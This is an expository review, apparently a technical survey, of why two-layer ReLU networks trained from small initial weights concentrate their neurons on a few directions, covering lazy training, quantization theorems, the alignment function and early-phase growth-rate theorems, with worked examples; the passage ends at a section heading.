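# Why a few neurons shape the early decision boundary in networks trained from small initial weights

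## Two-layer networks, small initial weights and the meanings of simplicity bias

A neural network sorts inputs into classes by passing them through many simple units, or neurons, whose weights start random and change during training. When a network with one hidden layer starts from very small weights, its neurons first turn toward a few directions that depend only on the training data, so adding neurons does not add directions. The neurons in the best of those directions then grow much faster than the rest, and the boundary between the classes comes to depend on them alone. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves a version of this for the early and middle stages of training on general two-class data. In one of the paper's experiments, 4,096 neurons started in random directions and almost all ended up pointing in one of four.

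### The network

Each input is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, and the network computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}u_j\,\phi(v_j\cdot x).$$

The network has $m$ neurons. Neuron $j$ computes the weighted sum $v_j\cdot x$ of the input's coordinates, applies a fixed function $\phi$, and adds the result, multiplied by $u_j$, to the output. $\phi$ is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\phi(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead. This notation also covers a constant shift inside the neuron, since one can append a 1 to every input and let the last entry of $v_j$ act as the shift.

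The vector $v_j$ has a length $\|v_j\|$, its norm, and a direction $v_j/\|v_j\|$. The direction settles which inputs activate the neuron. A ReLU neuron outputs zero on one side of the hyperplane $v_j\cdot x=0$ and slopes upward on the other, and the norm affects only the steepness of the slope. Two ReLU neurons with the same direction therefore do the work of one. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, write out the identity: for any $\alpha>0$,

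$$u_1\phi(\alpha v\cdot x)+u_2\phi(v\cdot x)=(\alpha u_1+u_2)\,\phi(v\cdot x).$$

A thousand neurons on one direction collapse in the same way into a single effective neuron.

In a two-class problem, the labels are $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, the predicted label is the sign of $f(x)$, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where $f$ changes sign. The number of directions limits how intricate that boundary can be. If the inputs have two coordinates and no appended 1, each direction contributes one line through the origin along which $f$ can bend, so $k$ directions cut the plane into at most $2k$ wedges, however many neurons the network has. Inside each wedge $f$ is linear, so the boundary cannot bend there.

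### Training, and two facts about it

Training lowers a loss, averaged over the $n$ training examples. For classification the usual one is the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-y f(x)})$, which shrinks as $f(x)$ grows in the direction of the correct label but never reaches zero. For regression, where the labels are arbitrary numbers, it is the square loss $(f(x)-y)^2$. Gradient descent changes the weights in steps, each one downhill on the loss. Most of the theory treats gradient flow instead, the limit of infinitely small steps, because a differential equation describes it. Write $g_i$ for minus the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the output $f(x_i)$. Then

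$$\frac{du_j}{dt}=\frac1n\sum_i g_i\,\phi(v_j\cdot x_i),\qquad \frac{dv_j}{dt}=\frac{u_j}{n}\sum_i g_i\,\phi'(v_j\cdot x_i)\,x_i .$$

The neurons affect one another only through the $g_i$. While the output stays near zero, the $g_i$ stay near their starting values ($y_i/2$ for the logistic loss), so each neuron moves as if the others were absent. A function $G$ of the neuron's direction guides this motion, and $G$ depends only on the data.

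ReLU has a corner at zero, where $\phi'$ is undefined, which causes a technical difficulty. Tsoy and Konstantinov replace ReLU with a very slightly smoothed version. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, keep the corner and use a generalized derivative, but the equation may then have more than one solution.

Homogeneity is the first of two properties that the later arguments depend on. Multiplying every weight by $c>0$ multiplies the output by $c^2$, because one factor of $c$ comes out of $\phi$ from $v_j$ and another comes from $u_j$. Let $\sigma$ be the initialization scale, the factor that multiplies all the random starting weights. Then the starting output is 10,000 times smaller with $\sigma=0.01$ than with $\sigma=1$, but the sign of $f$, and therefore the decision boundary, is the same.

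The other property is balancedness: under gradient flow, $u_j^2-\|v_j\|^2$ stays constant for every neuron. The derivation takes two lines:

$$\frac{d}{dt}u_j^2=2u_j\frac{du_j}{dt}=\frac2n\sum_i g_i\,u_j\,\phi(v_j\cdot x_i),$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|v_j\|^2=2v_j\cdot\frac{dv_j}{dt}=\frac2n\sum_i g_i\,u_j\,\phi'(v_j\cdot x_i)\,(v_j\cdot x_i).$$

For ReLU and leaky ReLU, $\phi(z)=\phi'(z)\,z$, so the right-hand sides are equal. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved the general form in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*. It covers networks of any depth and compares the squared norms of the weights entering and leaving each neuron. The law holds exactly only for gradient flow. With finite steps, the difference between the squared norms can drift.

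Balancedness fixes the sign of each output weight $u_j$ if $|u_j|\ge\|v_j\|$ at the start. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume equality, which then holds throughout training, so the speed at which $u_j$ changes is at most a constant times $|u_j|$. The weight can therefore shrink exponentially but cannot reach zero in finite time, so its sign never changes. Boursier and Flammarion allow the inequality and reach the same conclusion. If $\|v_j\|$ is larger, $u_j$ can pass through zero, and they report that some output weights do change sign in the first phase of training when the start is unbalanced. An imbalance that starts at order $\sigma^2$ stays at that order, so it hardly matters once the neuron's weights have grown to order one.

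A balanced neuron contributes $\pm\|v_j\|^2$ times a function of its direction to the output. A neuron whose $\|v_j\|$ is ten times its neighbour's therefore counts a hundred times as much, so a minority of neurons can largely determine the decision boundary even though the others are still present.

### Small weights, large weights and width

The neurons hardly turn if the weights start large. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) studied this case in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* and named it lazy training. Any network behaves at first like its linearization, the first-order Taylor expansion in the weights around their starting point, and in the lazy regime it continues to do so until training stops. A two-layer network in this regime amounts to a linear fit on the random features it started with.

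A rough calculation shows why size has this effect. A balanced neuron of norm $R$ contributes about $R^2$ to the output, and turning it by a small angle $\delta$ changes that contribution by about $R^2\delta$. If $m$ neurons turn together, the output changes by about $mR^2\delta$. To fit labels of size one, the neurons only need to turn by $\delta\approx 1/(mR^2)$, which is tiny when $mR^2$ is large. When $mR^2$ is small, turning alone cannot fit the labels, so the neurons have to grow first, and they change direction as they grow.

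Chizat and colleagues trained a 20-neuron network to fit labels that a three-neuron network had generated for 15 points in the plane. When the initial weights were small, the 20 neurons moved to the directions of the three neurons that generated the labels. The network fitted the points about equally well from large initial weights, but its neurons barely moved. With 100-dimensional inputs, error on new data rose with the scale of the initial weights.

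They also forced image classifiers into the lazy regime on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The test accuracy of a wide VGG-11 network fell from 89.7% to 61.7%. Some of that drop came from poor optimization, since the linearized network reached only 61.0% accuracy on its training images. The result is therefore good evidence that successful image networks are not lazy, but weaker evidence about how well a lazy network would generalize if it could fit the data.

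The quantity $mR^2$ depends on the width $m$, so "small weights" is well defined only once we specify how the weights scale as $m$ grows. If the size of each weight stays fixed as neurons are added, the network gradually enters the lazy regime. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020) mapped how the training regime depends on this scaling in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*. Their main coordinate is the product of the typical starting sizes of a neuron's output and input weights, divided by any constant that scales the network's whole output. The table applies their criterion to some common initialization schemes.

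| Starting scheme | Product, at width $m$ | $m$ times the product | Limit of infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and LeCun (practical recipes) | about $1/\sqrt m$ | grows | lazy |
| Neural tangent kernel scaling (theory) | $1/\sqrt m$ | grows | lazy |
| Xavier (practical recipe) | about $1/m$ | constant | on the border |
| Mean-field scaling (theory) | $1/m$ | constant | on the border |
| Smaller still, e.g. $m^{-1.75}$ | $m^{-1.75}$ | shrinks | condensed |

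"Condensed" means that the active neurons gather on a few directions. Luo and colleagues proved that the relative change of the input weights during training tends to zero in the lazy region and to infinity in the condensed one. They showed the gathering by experiment. With 1,000 neurons and four training points on a line, a product of $m^{-0.5}$ left the neurons' directions almost unchanged, and the fitted curve was jagged. A product of $m^{-1.75}$ gathered the active neurons on a few directions, and the curve became straight segments between the points. If the output weights start far enough below the input weights, the output layer does the fitting and the network is lazy even when the product is small.

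These results describe a limit, and a finite network with He initialization need not be lazy. Xu and colleagues advise holding the exponent of $m$ fixed when widening a network, rather than the standard deviation of the weights. The named initialization schemes in software such as PyTorch fix an exponent without showing it to the user.

Theorems about small initial weights differ in whether the required scale can depend on the number of neurons, $m$. Tsoy and Konstantinov fix $m$ and send $\sigma$ to zero, so how small $\sigma$ must be can depend on $m$. Boursier and Flammarion give each weight a size of order $\lambda/\sqrt m$, which makes $mR^2$ of order $\lambda^2$ at every width. Their threshold for $\lambda$ depends on the data but not on $m$, so their theorem, unlike Tsoy and Konstantinov's, still applies as $m$ goes to infinity.

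### What "simplicity bias" refers to

*Simplicity bias* is a loose term. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several notions of simplicity in the literature that are not equivalent, and distinguishes the simplicity of a finished network from the order in which a network learns.

Many researchers use "simplicity bias" to mean that networks learn simple functions before complicated ones. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) collects examples. Linear networks with small initial weights learn the most relevant directions of the target first, and convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 learn nearly linear functions before more complex ones.

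Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, used the term differently, to describe which features a network relies on after training. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. In one of their datasets, the first coordinate separates the classes with a single cut, while every other coordinate arranges them in five alternating slabs and needs four cuts. Any one coordinate is enough for perfect accuracy. They tested which coordinates a trained network used by shuffling their values across examples. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network to guessing, while shuffling all the others made essentially no difference. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, call this outcome extreme simplicity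 bias. A network can learn simple features first without showing this extreme bias, because it may later use the complex features too.

Tsoy and Konstantinov use "simplicity bias" to mean that a small set of neurons, clustered in a few directions, controls the network's output. From here on, the term has that sense unless otherwise qualified.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) defines a simple function as one that few hidden units can express, which for ReLU networks means a function with few kinks. By this definition, a network whose neurons share a few directions computes a simple function. The paper describes training that alternates between plateaus and sudden drops in the loss. The number of effective units rises from one plateau to the next, so the network learns simpler functions first. With a different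 initialization, the same architecture can learn smoothly instead of in stages.

Having few early directions is less closely linked to a final reliance on simple features. Few directions mean few pieces in the decision boundary, the quantity Shah and colleagues count. But each direction combines all the input coordinates, so a single direction can use several features at once. The number of directions can also grow, since Xu and colleagues observe that the number of clusters typically rises during training. Showing that a few early directions lead to extreme simplicity bias at the end of training requires a further argument, which so far exists only for particular kinds of data.

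### Help or harm

The older view is that simplicity bias helps networks generalize. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, some of which do badly on new data, and a preference for simple functions would steer training away from those. Condensation is a possible mechanism, because a wide network whose neurons align with a few directions behaves like a narrow one and is less able to overfit.

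Shah and colleagues argued that simplicity bias can be harmful. Their illustration is a classifier that tells swans from bears by colour alone and so gets polar bears wrong. Their more surprising result is on data where the simple coordinate is noisy. The best straight cut on that coordinate gets 95% right and the slab coordinates allow 100%, yet the networks still relied on the simple coordinate alone. The bias therefore reduced accuracy even on the distribution the networks were trained on. The datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that the results extend to ordinary data.

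Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, that whether a simplicity bias helps depends on the task. They used an outer training loop to select the activation function $\phi$. On image tasks, the selected function was almost identical to ReLU and its close relatives. Functions that favour more complexity did better on tabular data, regression, and problems with an easy shortcut.

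Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that the features a network learns also depend on the amount of data. They treat learning as compression, where using a complex feature helps only if it shortens the description of the labels enough to make up for its own longer description. More examples can therefore move a network off a spurious shortcut, and fewer can keep it from learning a complex but unreliable cue. On their semi-synthetic benchmark, networks switched features in the same order as an optimal compressor would. They measure simplicity by description length and do not examine neuron directions, so their results bear only indirectly on condensation.

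## Points on a line: a 200-neuron network that draws a few straight pieces

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) first described neurons gathering on a few directions, in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*. Their simplest experiment used inputs on a line, where one can plot the whole learned function. They fitted a network with 200 hidden neurons to five points, $x=-2,-1,0,1,2$ with labels $y=1,0,1,0,1$. A network of that size can join five points with almost any curve. When trained from small initial weights, it usually joined them with straight segments, forming a W.

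Larger initial weights gave arbitrary curves through the same points. To isolate the effect of scale, Maennel and colleagues drew one set of random weights and multiplied it by different values of $\sigma$. They plotted the results for $\sigma=0.8$, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, but the pieces looked straight only at 0.1 and below. Deeper networks also produced straight pieces, though the analysis covers only networks with one hidden layer. In a two-dimensional test, the inputs were the corners of a square, labelled 0, 1, 2 and 3 clockwise, and the trained network computed a function that two neurons could express.

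### How the kinks move

With the appended 1, a neuron on a line computes $\phi(wx+b)$. Its output has a kink at $x=-b/w$, where the neuron switches between inactive and active. The direction of the vector $(w,b)$ determines where the kink lies and on which side of it the neuron is active. At the kink, the slope of $f$ changes by $u|w|$, so a positive output weight $u$ bends the graph upward and a negative one bends it downward. A network with 200 neurons can have 200 kinks, but the W needs only three, at −1, 0 and 1.

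Maennel and colleagues observed two stages of training. First the kinks moved along the line and aligned with one another while the training loss stayed nearly constant, and then the loss fell. The kinks could move with little effect on the loss because the neurons were still too small to contribute much to the output.

In plotted runs with 50 neurons on five points and 100 neurons on ten points, the kinks ended up at training points, except those of neurons that stayed tiny, and the final function had the minimum number of pieces. In another run, the training points came from a W-shaped function with five pieces. The kinks gathered at that function's turning points, so the number of pieces depended on the target's shape rather than on the number of training points.

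For the original five points, one can work out the first stage by hand. While the output is near zero, a neuron with a positive output weight turns toward the sum of $y_i\,(x_i,1)$ over the points on which it is active. Take a neuron that is active to the right of its kink, with the kink somewhere between −1 and 0. It is active on the points 0, 1 and 2, whose labels are 1, 0 and 1, so the sum is

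$$(0,1)+(2,1)=(2,2).$$

A neuron that points along $(2,2)$ has its kink at $x=-1$, so the kink moves left until it reaches that point. The same calculation for other starting positions shows that the kink of every such right-facing neuron moves toward −1 if it starts between −2 and 2. By symmetry, the kinks of the left-facing ones move toward +1. Neurons that are active on all five points turn toward $(0,3)$, which gives a constant function. The positive neurons therefore turn toward one of three directions, regardless of how many neurons there are.

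These three directions cannot produce the W by themselves, because the W bends downward at 0 and only a neuron with a negative output weight can create that bend. No label is negative, so neurons with negative output weights shrink at first. They can grow only after the network's output has risen above the label at some training point. The middle kink must therefore form later in training.

### The quantization theorem

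The calculation depends only on which points activate the neuron. With $K$ training points on a line, the possible vectors $(w,b)$ fall into $2K$ wedges, and neurons in the same wedge are active on the same points, so there are only finitely many sums a neuron can turn toward. For many wedges, a neuron turning toward the sum leaves the wedge before it arrives, so it does not settle there. Neurons settle in the extremal directions, which are the local maxima and minima of $G$. The general argument is in the next section.

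The quantization theorem of Maennel and colleagues concerns the function at the end of training. If a network of any width is trained by gradient flow on fixed data, its final function converges to one of finitely many functions as $\sigma$ goes to zero. The data alone determine the list of possible functions. The result holds with probability one over the random starting weights.

Each function on the list is the result of choosing a set of extremal directions, placing one very small neuron on each, and training this small network to convergence. With $q$ extremal directions, the list has at most $2^q$ functions, one for each possible set. Width affects only which directions receive a neuron, and a very wide network will probably have neurons on all of them.

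For $K$ points on a line, Maennel and colleagues bound the number of kinks by $2K+1$. Five points allow at most 11 kinks, even with 200 neurons. For $d$-dimensional inputs the bound is weak, because the number of regions can grow like $K^d$. In their experiments the number of extremal directions was much smaller and depended on the labels as well as the inputs.

A second theorem connects the list to networks that grow one neuron at a time:

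1. Start with no neurons.
2. Compute the extremal directions from the current errors and add one very small neuron along one of them.
3. Train all the neurons to convergence, then return to step 2.

Growing a network in this way can reproduce every function on the list, with no more neurons than there were directions in the set. This works because groups of neurons aligned with different directions grow at different exponential rates. A smaller $\sigma$ increases the time between one group becoming large and the next, and in the limit as $\sigma \to 0$, each group becomes large only after the network has finished adjusting to the previous one. Later theories of learning in steps, covered below, develop this idea.

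Growing can also produce functions that are not on the list, because it recomputes the directions after adding each neuron. If the training error is positive, adding some new neuron can always reduce it. Maennel and colleagues conjectured that growing reaches zero error after adding a number of neurons roughly proportional to $K$.

### What the idealization leaves out

Maennel and colleagues work out the alignment phase in detail but call the rest of their argument a "physicist's proof". In that part, they need to show that a network with small but finite weights stays close to the idealized one for the rest of training. For ordinary differential equations, a standard theorem guarantees that nearby starting points give nearby solutions. Here the equation changes whenever a neuron crosses into another region, and they only sketch why the guarantee should still hold. They also do not say how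 small $\sigma$ has to be.

Boursier and Flammarion later proved the alignment step with an explicit threshold for the initial scale. Their main theorem requires that $G$ have no saddle points, which always holds for inputs with two coordinates, such as points on a line with an appended 1. But the theorem covers only the early phase, so it does not prove the claim about the final function.

The other limitation would remain even with a complete proof. Suppose all the inputs lie strictly between −1 and 1 and all the labels are positive. The vectors $(x_i,1)$ then make acute angles with one another. Whichever points activate a positive neuron, the sum it turns toward has a positive inner product with every $(x_i,1)$, so the neuron ends up active on all the inputs. There is only one extremal direction, and in the limit the whole network acts as a single neuron, which can fit the data only if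 the labeled points lie on a straight line.

Rescaling the inputs can therefore change the prediction. In the five-point example, dividing the inputs by three would merge the three directions into one, although the graph would still be a W.

Maennel and colleagues concluded that infinitesimal weights are too strict a model of small weights. When the weights are small but finite, the first phase is shorter, and some tiny neurons still point in other directions when the loss begins to fall. Because these neurons can grow later, the growing network may be the better model of what happens in practice.

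This late growth does not always complete the fit. Boursier and Flammarion proved that it fails on a three-point dataset, which a later section covers. They also trained a wide network on 40 points on a line, labeled by an eight-neuron network. The learned function was at first equivalent to a single neuron, then to about four, and finally to five. It missed two small bumps in the target because no neurons remained in the narrow ranges of directions needed to fit them. The five-neuron function still approximated the data well, so an incomplete fit need not mean poor predictions on new points.

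### Greedy training on handwritten digits

To test the idealization on a harder task, Maennel and colleagues wrote a greedy version of the growing procedure. It starts with a full set of small random neurons, all frozen. For each frozen neuron in turn, the algorithm trains that neuron for a few steps together with those already in use, records the loss, and restores the earlier weights. It then keeps the neuron that gave the lowest loss, trains the enlarged group for longer, and repeats the process until the training loss is very small.

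They compared this algorithm with ordinary gradient descent on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, using 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 training examples. The two methods reached very similar test accuracy on large training sets, but ordinary gradient descent generalized clearly better on small ones. The greedy networks used very few neurons relative to the number of examples. Both methods needed similar numbers of neurons to classify every training image correctly.

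An ensemble of greedy networks seemed to come closer to the accuracy of the ordinary network with the same total number of neurons. Maennel and colleagues suggested that gradient descent on a large network partly creates such an ensemble, but said the idea needed more evidence. Their comparison supports the idealized model only indirectly, because two networks can have the same accuracy with quite different neurons. The MNIST results do not show whether the ordinary network's neurons had gathered on a few directions.

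### Later results on one-dimensional inputs

*Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2019) explains why some initial weights lead to curves and others to straight pieces. For regression with a single input, the paper shows that the outcome depends on $u^2-w^2-b^2$, which balancedness keeps constant for each neuron. If the hidden weights start much larger than the output weights, the network is lazy and the kinks stay spread along the input axis, so their many small bends look like a smooth curve. For suitable uniform starting weights, a very wide network converges to a cubic spline, the curve through the data points with the least total squared second derivative.

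If the output weights start much larger, the kinks do move. They collect at data points where the error is large and opposite in sign to a weighted average of the errors nearby, and the fitted curve is close to straight segments. Maennel and colleagues scaled both layers together, so at $\sigma=0.8$ the random starting function was also sizeable. Some of it probably remained after training, which would explain why their curves looked arbitrary rather than smooth. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) reports that kinks also gather near data points at intermediate scales, giving a fit close to linear interpolation.

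Networks can also learn functions with few pieces without starting from small weights. Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2021), in *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks*, studied regression with random noise in each training step and a penalty on large weights. For very wide networks and vanishing noise, they proved that the final function is piecewise linear with at most three kinks between neighbouring inputs. The number of kinks therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of training points, as in Maennel and colleagues' bound. The kinks can lie away from the data, and there can be more of them than a fit requires. In one example, the network had two kinks when one would have been enough.

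In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) extended the result to inputs of any dimension. They proved that the neurons end up along at most $2P-1$ directions, where $P$ is the number of ways a hyperplane can split the training inputs into two classes.

For classification, Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022) proved a bound that also does not grow with the number of training points, $n$, in *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*. They assumed the labels are the signs of the outputs of a network with $r$ neurons, so the label changes at most $r$ times along the line. Once gradient flow on the logistic loss classifies every example correctly with an average loss below $1/n$, the network converges, up to an overall scale, to one with at most $32r+67$ linear pieces. The bound holds for any width and any initial weights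 from which training reaches that loss. It is loose, since it allows 99 pieces for a single change of label, where one straight line is enough. Safran and colleagues note that the constants can be improved.

Their proof uses the end of training. By then each neuron satisfies

$$(w_j,b_j)=u_j\sum_{i\ \text{active}}\mu_i\,y_i\,(x_i,1),$$

where the numbers $\mu_i\ge 0$ are zero except for the training points with the smallest margin $y_i f(x_i)$. The five-point calculation gave a similar condition: a neuron comes to rest when it points along a weighted sum of its active inputs. The difference is that the weights $\mu_i$ depend on the final classifier, whereas in early alignment the weights come from the labels alone. Safran and colleagues show that this condition allows only a constant number of kinks in each stretch where the label stays the same.

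They also proved that training reaches the required loss, but only from an initialization unlike that of Maennel and colleagues. The hidden weights start very large and the output weights very small, so the network is lazy at first. The surplus pieces disappear only in the limit of infinite training time. Their theorem therefore confirms that a very wide network can end up with few straight pieces, but through a different mechanism from early alignment.

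## Arbitrary training data: why a few directions outgrow the rest

The calculation for five points on a line depended only on which points activated each neuron, so the same reasoning works for any two-class training set in any dimension. Each neuron turns toward a particular direction, which determines how fast it grows. A few directions come to dominate because neurons grow faster along them than along others. Tsoy and Konstantinov turned this comparison of growth rates into a theorem.

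### The alignment function

With the logistic loss, example $i$ pulls on the weights with strength

$$g_i=\frac{y_i}{1+e^{y_i f(x_i)}}.$$

As a function of $f(x_i)$, this never has a slope steeper than 1/4, so $g_i$ differs from $y_i/2$, its value at zero output, by at most $|f(x_i)|/4$. As long as the output stays below 0.01, the pull of each example stays within 0.0025 of one half. Replacing every $g_i$ by $y_i/2$ therefore changes little, and each neuron then follows its own equations:

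$$\frac{du}{dt}=G(v),\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=u\,\nabla G(v),\qquad G(v)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\phi(v\cdot x_i).$$

The alignment function $G$ measures how well the activity of a neuron with input weights $v$ matches the labels. It is large and positive if the neuron responds mostly to positive examples, and large and negative if it responds mostly to negative ones. For another loss, one replaces $y_i/2$ with minus the derivative of the loss at zero output. For the square loss, this is proportional to $y_i$.

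The next step is to separate a neuron's direction from its norm. Write $v=R\hat v$, where $\hat v$ has length one, let $s=\pm1$ be the sign of the output weight, and assume a balanced start, so that $|u|=R$ throughout. Homogeneity gives $G(v)=R\,G(\hat v)$, and $\nabla G$ depends only on the direction. The equations become

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=s\,G(\hat v)\,R,\qquad \frac{d\hat v}{dt}=s\,\big[\nabla G(\hat v)-G(\hat v)\,\hat v\big].$$

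The bracket is the part of the gradient tangent to the unit sphere. A neuron therefore turns to increase $G$ if its output weight is positive and to decrease $G$ if it is negative. The norm $R$ does not appear in the second equation, so a neuron of norm $10^{-8}$ turns as fast as one of norm 0.01. In the first equation, $R$ multiplies the right-hand side, so the norm changes exponentially at the rate $s\,G(\hat v)$. This rate never falls as the neuron turns, because its time derivative is the squared length of the bracket.

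A neuron stops turning when the bracket is zero. For ReLU, $\nabla G$ is $1/(2n)$ times the sum of $y_i x_i$ over the examples that activate the neuron. A positive neuron therefore stops turning when it points along its sum, as in the five-point example, and a growing negative neuron stops turning when it points against its sum. Each neuron's growth rate is then the length of its sum divided by $2n$. Some neurons never reach an extremal direction because they turn away from all the data, become inactive on every example, and stop moving.

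### A race between two directions

Suppose two training points lie in the plane at an angle of 120° to each other. The point $x_1$ has length 0.4 and label $+1$, and $x_2$ has length 0.32 and label $-1$. The maximum of $G$ is in the direction of $x_1$, where $x_2$ is inactive and $G=0.4/4=0.10$. The minimum is in the direction of $x_2$, where $G=-0.08$.

A neuron with a positive output weight turns toward $x_1$ if it starts within a certain 210° arc, and otherwise ends up inactive on both points. Neurons with negative output weights do the same with $x_2$. If signs and directions are random, about 29% of the neurons align with $x_1$, 29% align with $x_2$, and the remaining 42% become inactive on both points.

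If an aligned neuron from each group starts with norm $10^{-4}$, the faster one takes $\ln(1000)/0.10\approx69$ units of time to reach 0.1. Meanwhile, the slower one grows by a factor of $e^{0.08\cdot69}\approx250$, to 0.025. A neuron's output scales with the square of its norm, so the slower neuron contributes about one-sixteenth as much. With smaller initial weights, the faster neuron takes longer to reach 0.1, so the ratio between the two norms is larger by then.

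| Starting norm | Time for the faster neuron to reach 0.1 | Norm of the slower neuron | Ratio of their outputs | Angle of the boundary from $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 69 | 0.025 | 16 | 87° |
| $10^{-8}$ | 161 | 0.004 | about 630 | 89.9° |

The last column assumes that the two groups have the same number of neurons. Inputs between 30° and 90° from $x_1$, on the side of $x_2$, activate both groups. If the groups contributed equally, the decision boundary would lie halfway between the points, at 60°. As the faster group outgrows the other, the boundary moves toward 90°, where the faster neurons become inactive.

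Past 90°, the faster neurons output exactly zero. The slower neurons alone then determine the sign of the network's output, however small that output is, and the network still classifies $x_2$ correctly. Prominent neurons therefore control the boundary only among inputs that activate at least one of them.

For any two aligned neurons that start from norm $\sigma$, with growth rates $\rho_1>\rho_2$, the ratio of outputs when the faster one reaches norm $r$ is

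$$\left(\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)^{2(1-\rho_2/\rho_1)}.$$

When two growth rates are nearly equal, the initial weights must therefore be far smaller to produce a large difference in output. With rates of 0.10 and 0.099, a sixteenfold difference at $r=0.1$ requires a starting norm of about $10^{-61}$, which is below the smallest positive number in single-precision arithmetic, about $10^{-45}$.

The formula leaves out the time a neuron spends turning, when its growth rate is below its final value. The full expression is $R(t)=R(0)\exp\int_0^t s\,G(\hat v)\,d\tau$. A neuron has a head start if it begins close to its final direction or with a larger norm, and a group with more members has a larger combined output. For a given draw of the random weights, these advantages are factors that don't depend on $\sigma$. The advantage from a higher growth rate increases without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks,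 so it eventually outweighs them.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) uses an integral of this kind, called accumulated utility, to predict which neuron becomes large first. This is the first neuron whose integral reaches a threshold set by its starting norm. For the networks considered so far, the threshold is the logarithm of one over that norm, so halving the norm raises it by only $\ln 2\approx0.7$. But if a neuron squares its weighted sum and has a trainable output weight, its threshold is close to one over the starting norm. Halving the norm then doubles the threshold at every $\sigma$, so random differences in starting size still matter. Growth rate alone therefore determines which neuron becomes large first only when the output scales with the square of the weights. For diagonal linear networks, a simple model with one pair of weights per input coordinate,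 Kunin and colleagues proved that their approximation becomes exact as the initial weights approach zero. There is no general proof yet.

### The first theorem: which neurons become prominent

Tsoy and Konstantinov divide early training into two phases. In the first, the weights grow from $\sigma$ to a larger but still small size $r$. In the second, they grow from $r$ to a size that no longer depends on $\sigma$. The theorem on the first phase makes these assumptions:

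- The loss is logistic, the labels are $\pm1$, and every input has length at most one.
- Training follows gradient flow.
- The starting weights are $\sigma$ times a fixed random draw, with $|u_j|=\|v_j\|$ for every neuron.
- The activation is a smoothed ReLU, the average of ReLU over a ball of radius $\xi$ around the input. It equals ReLU except when the input lies within $\xi$ of the hyperplane where the neuron switches on.
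- The inputs have an odd number of coordinates.

The data need no other structure. In particular, no straight boundary has to separate the classes.

Let $G_{\max}$ be the largest value of $|G|$ on the unit sphere. A neuron is prominent if its direction converges to a point where $s_jG=G_{\max}$. The theorem states that there is a constant $\kappa^*>0$ such that, with $\sigma=r^{1+\kappa^*}$, the following holds at time $T_1=\ln(r/\sigma)/G_{\max}$ as $r\to0$:

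- Each prominent neuron has a norm proportional to $r$, up to an error of order $r^{1+\kappa^*}$, and its direction is within order $r^{\kappa^*}$ of a global extremum of $|G|$.
- Every other neuron $j$ has a norm of order at most $r^{1+\kappa_j}$, for some $\kappa_j>0$.

The size of any other neuron relative to the prominent ones is therefore of order $r^{\kappa_j}$, which tends to zero.

The theorem also implies that when starting directions are drawn uniformly from the sphere, the chance that no neuron reaches a given global extremum falls exponentially with the number of neurons, at a rate that depends on the data. In the two-point example, a random neuron has a 17/24 chance of not aligning with $x_1$, so the chance that none of 20 neurons aligns with it is about one in a thousand.

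The smoothing guarantees that $\nabla G$ changes continuously, which lets the proof bound the gap between the true network and the simplified equations. The proof uses the odd dimension to rule out a neuron climbing $G$ forever without settling on a direction. This step relies on an inequality for functions built from polynomials and roots. The smoothed ReLU is such a function in odd dimensions, but in even dimensions its formula also contains an arcsine. Tsoy and Konstantinov expect the theorem to hold in even dimensions too, and their experiments with two-dimensional inputs and ordinary ReLU agree with its predictions.

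Smoothing has a cost that is easy to miss. Tsoy and Konstantinov point out that $\xi$ can be far below machine precision, so the activation is ReLU for all practical purposes. But their proof gives

$$\kappa^*=\frac{2}{b/G_{\max}-1},\qquad \kappa_j=\kappa^*\left(1-\frac{\rho_j}{G_{\max}}\right),$$

where $\rho_j$ is the neuron's final growth rate and $b$ measures how abruptly the turning force can change with direction. For ReLU the force jumps when a neuron's hyperplane crosses a training point. Smoothing spreads the jump over a width of about $\xi$, so $b$ grows like $1/\xi$, and both exponents go to zero with $\xi$.

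Suppose $\kappa^*=0.02$ and $\sigma=10^{-8}$. Then $r$ is only about $1.4\times10^{-8}$, so the first phase ends when the prominent neurons have grown by roughly 40%. A neuron with 80% of the maximum growth rate is about 7% smaller at that point. In the simplified equations, the gap keeps growing, and the slower neuron is 25 times smaller by the time the faster one reaches 0.1. The theorem guarantees complete separation only in the limit, so it doesn't establish that $10^{-8}$, or any other particular scale, is small enough.

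### The second theorem: a small network inside the large one

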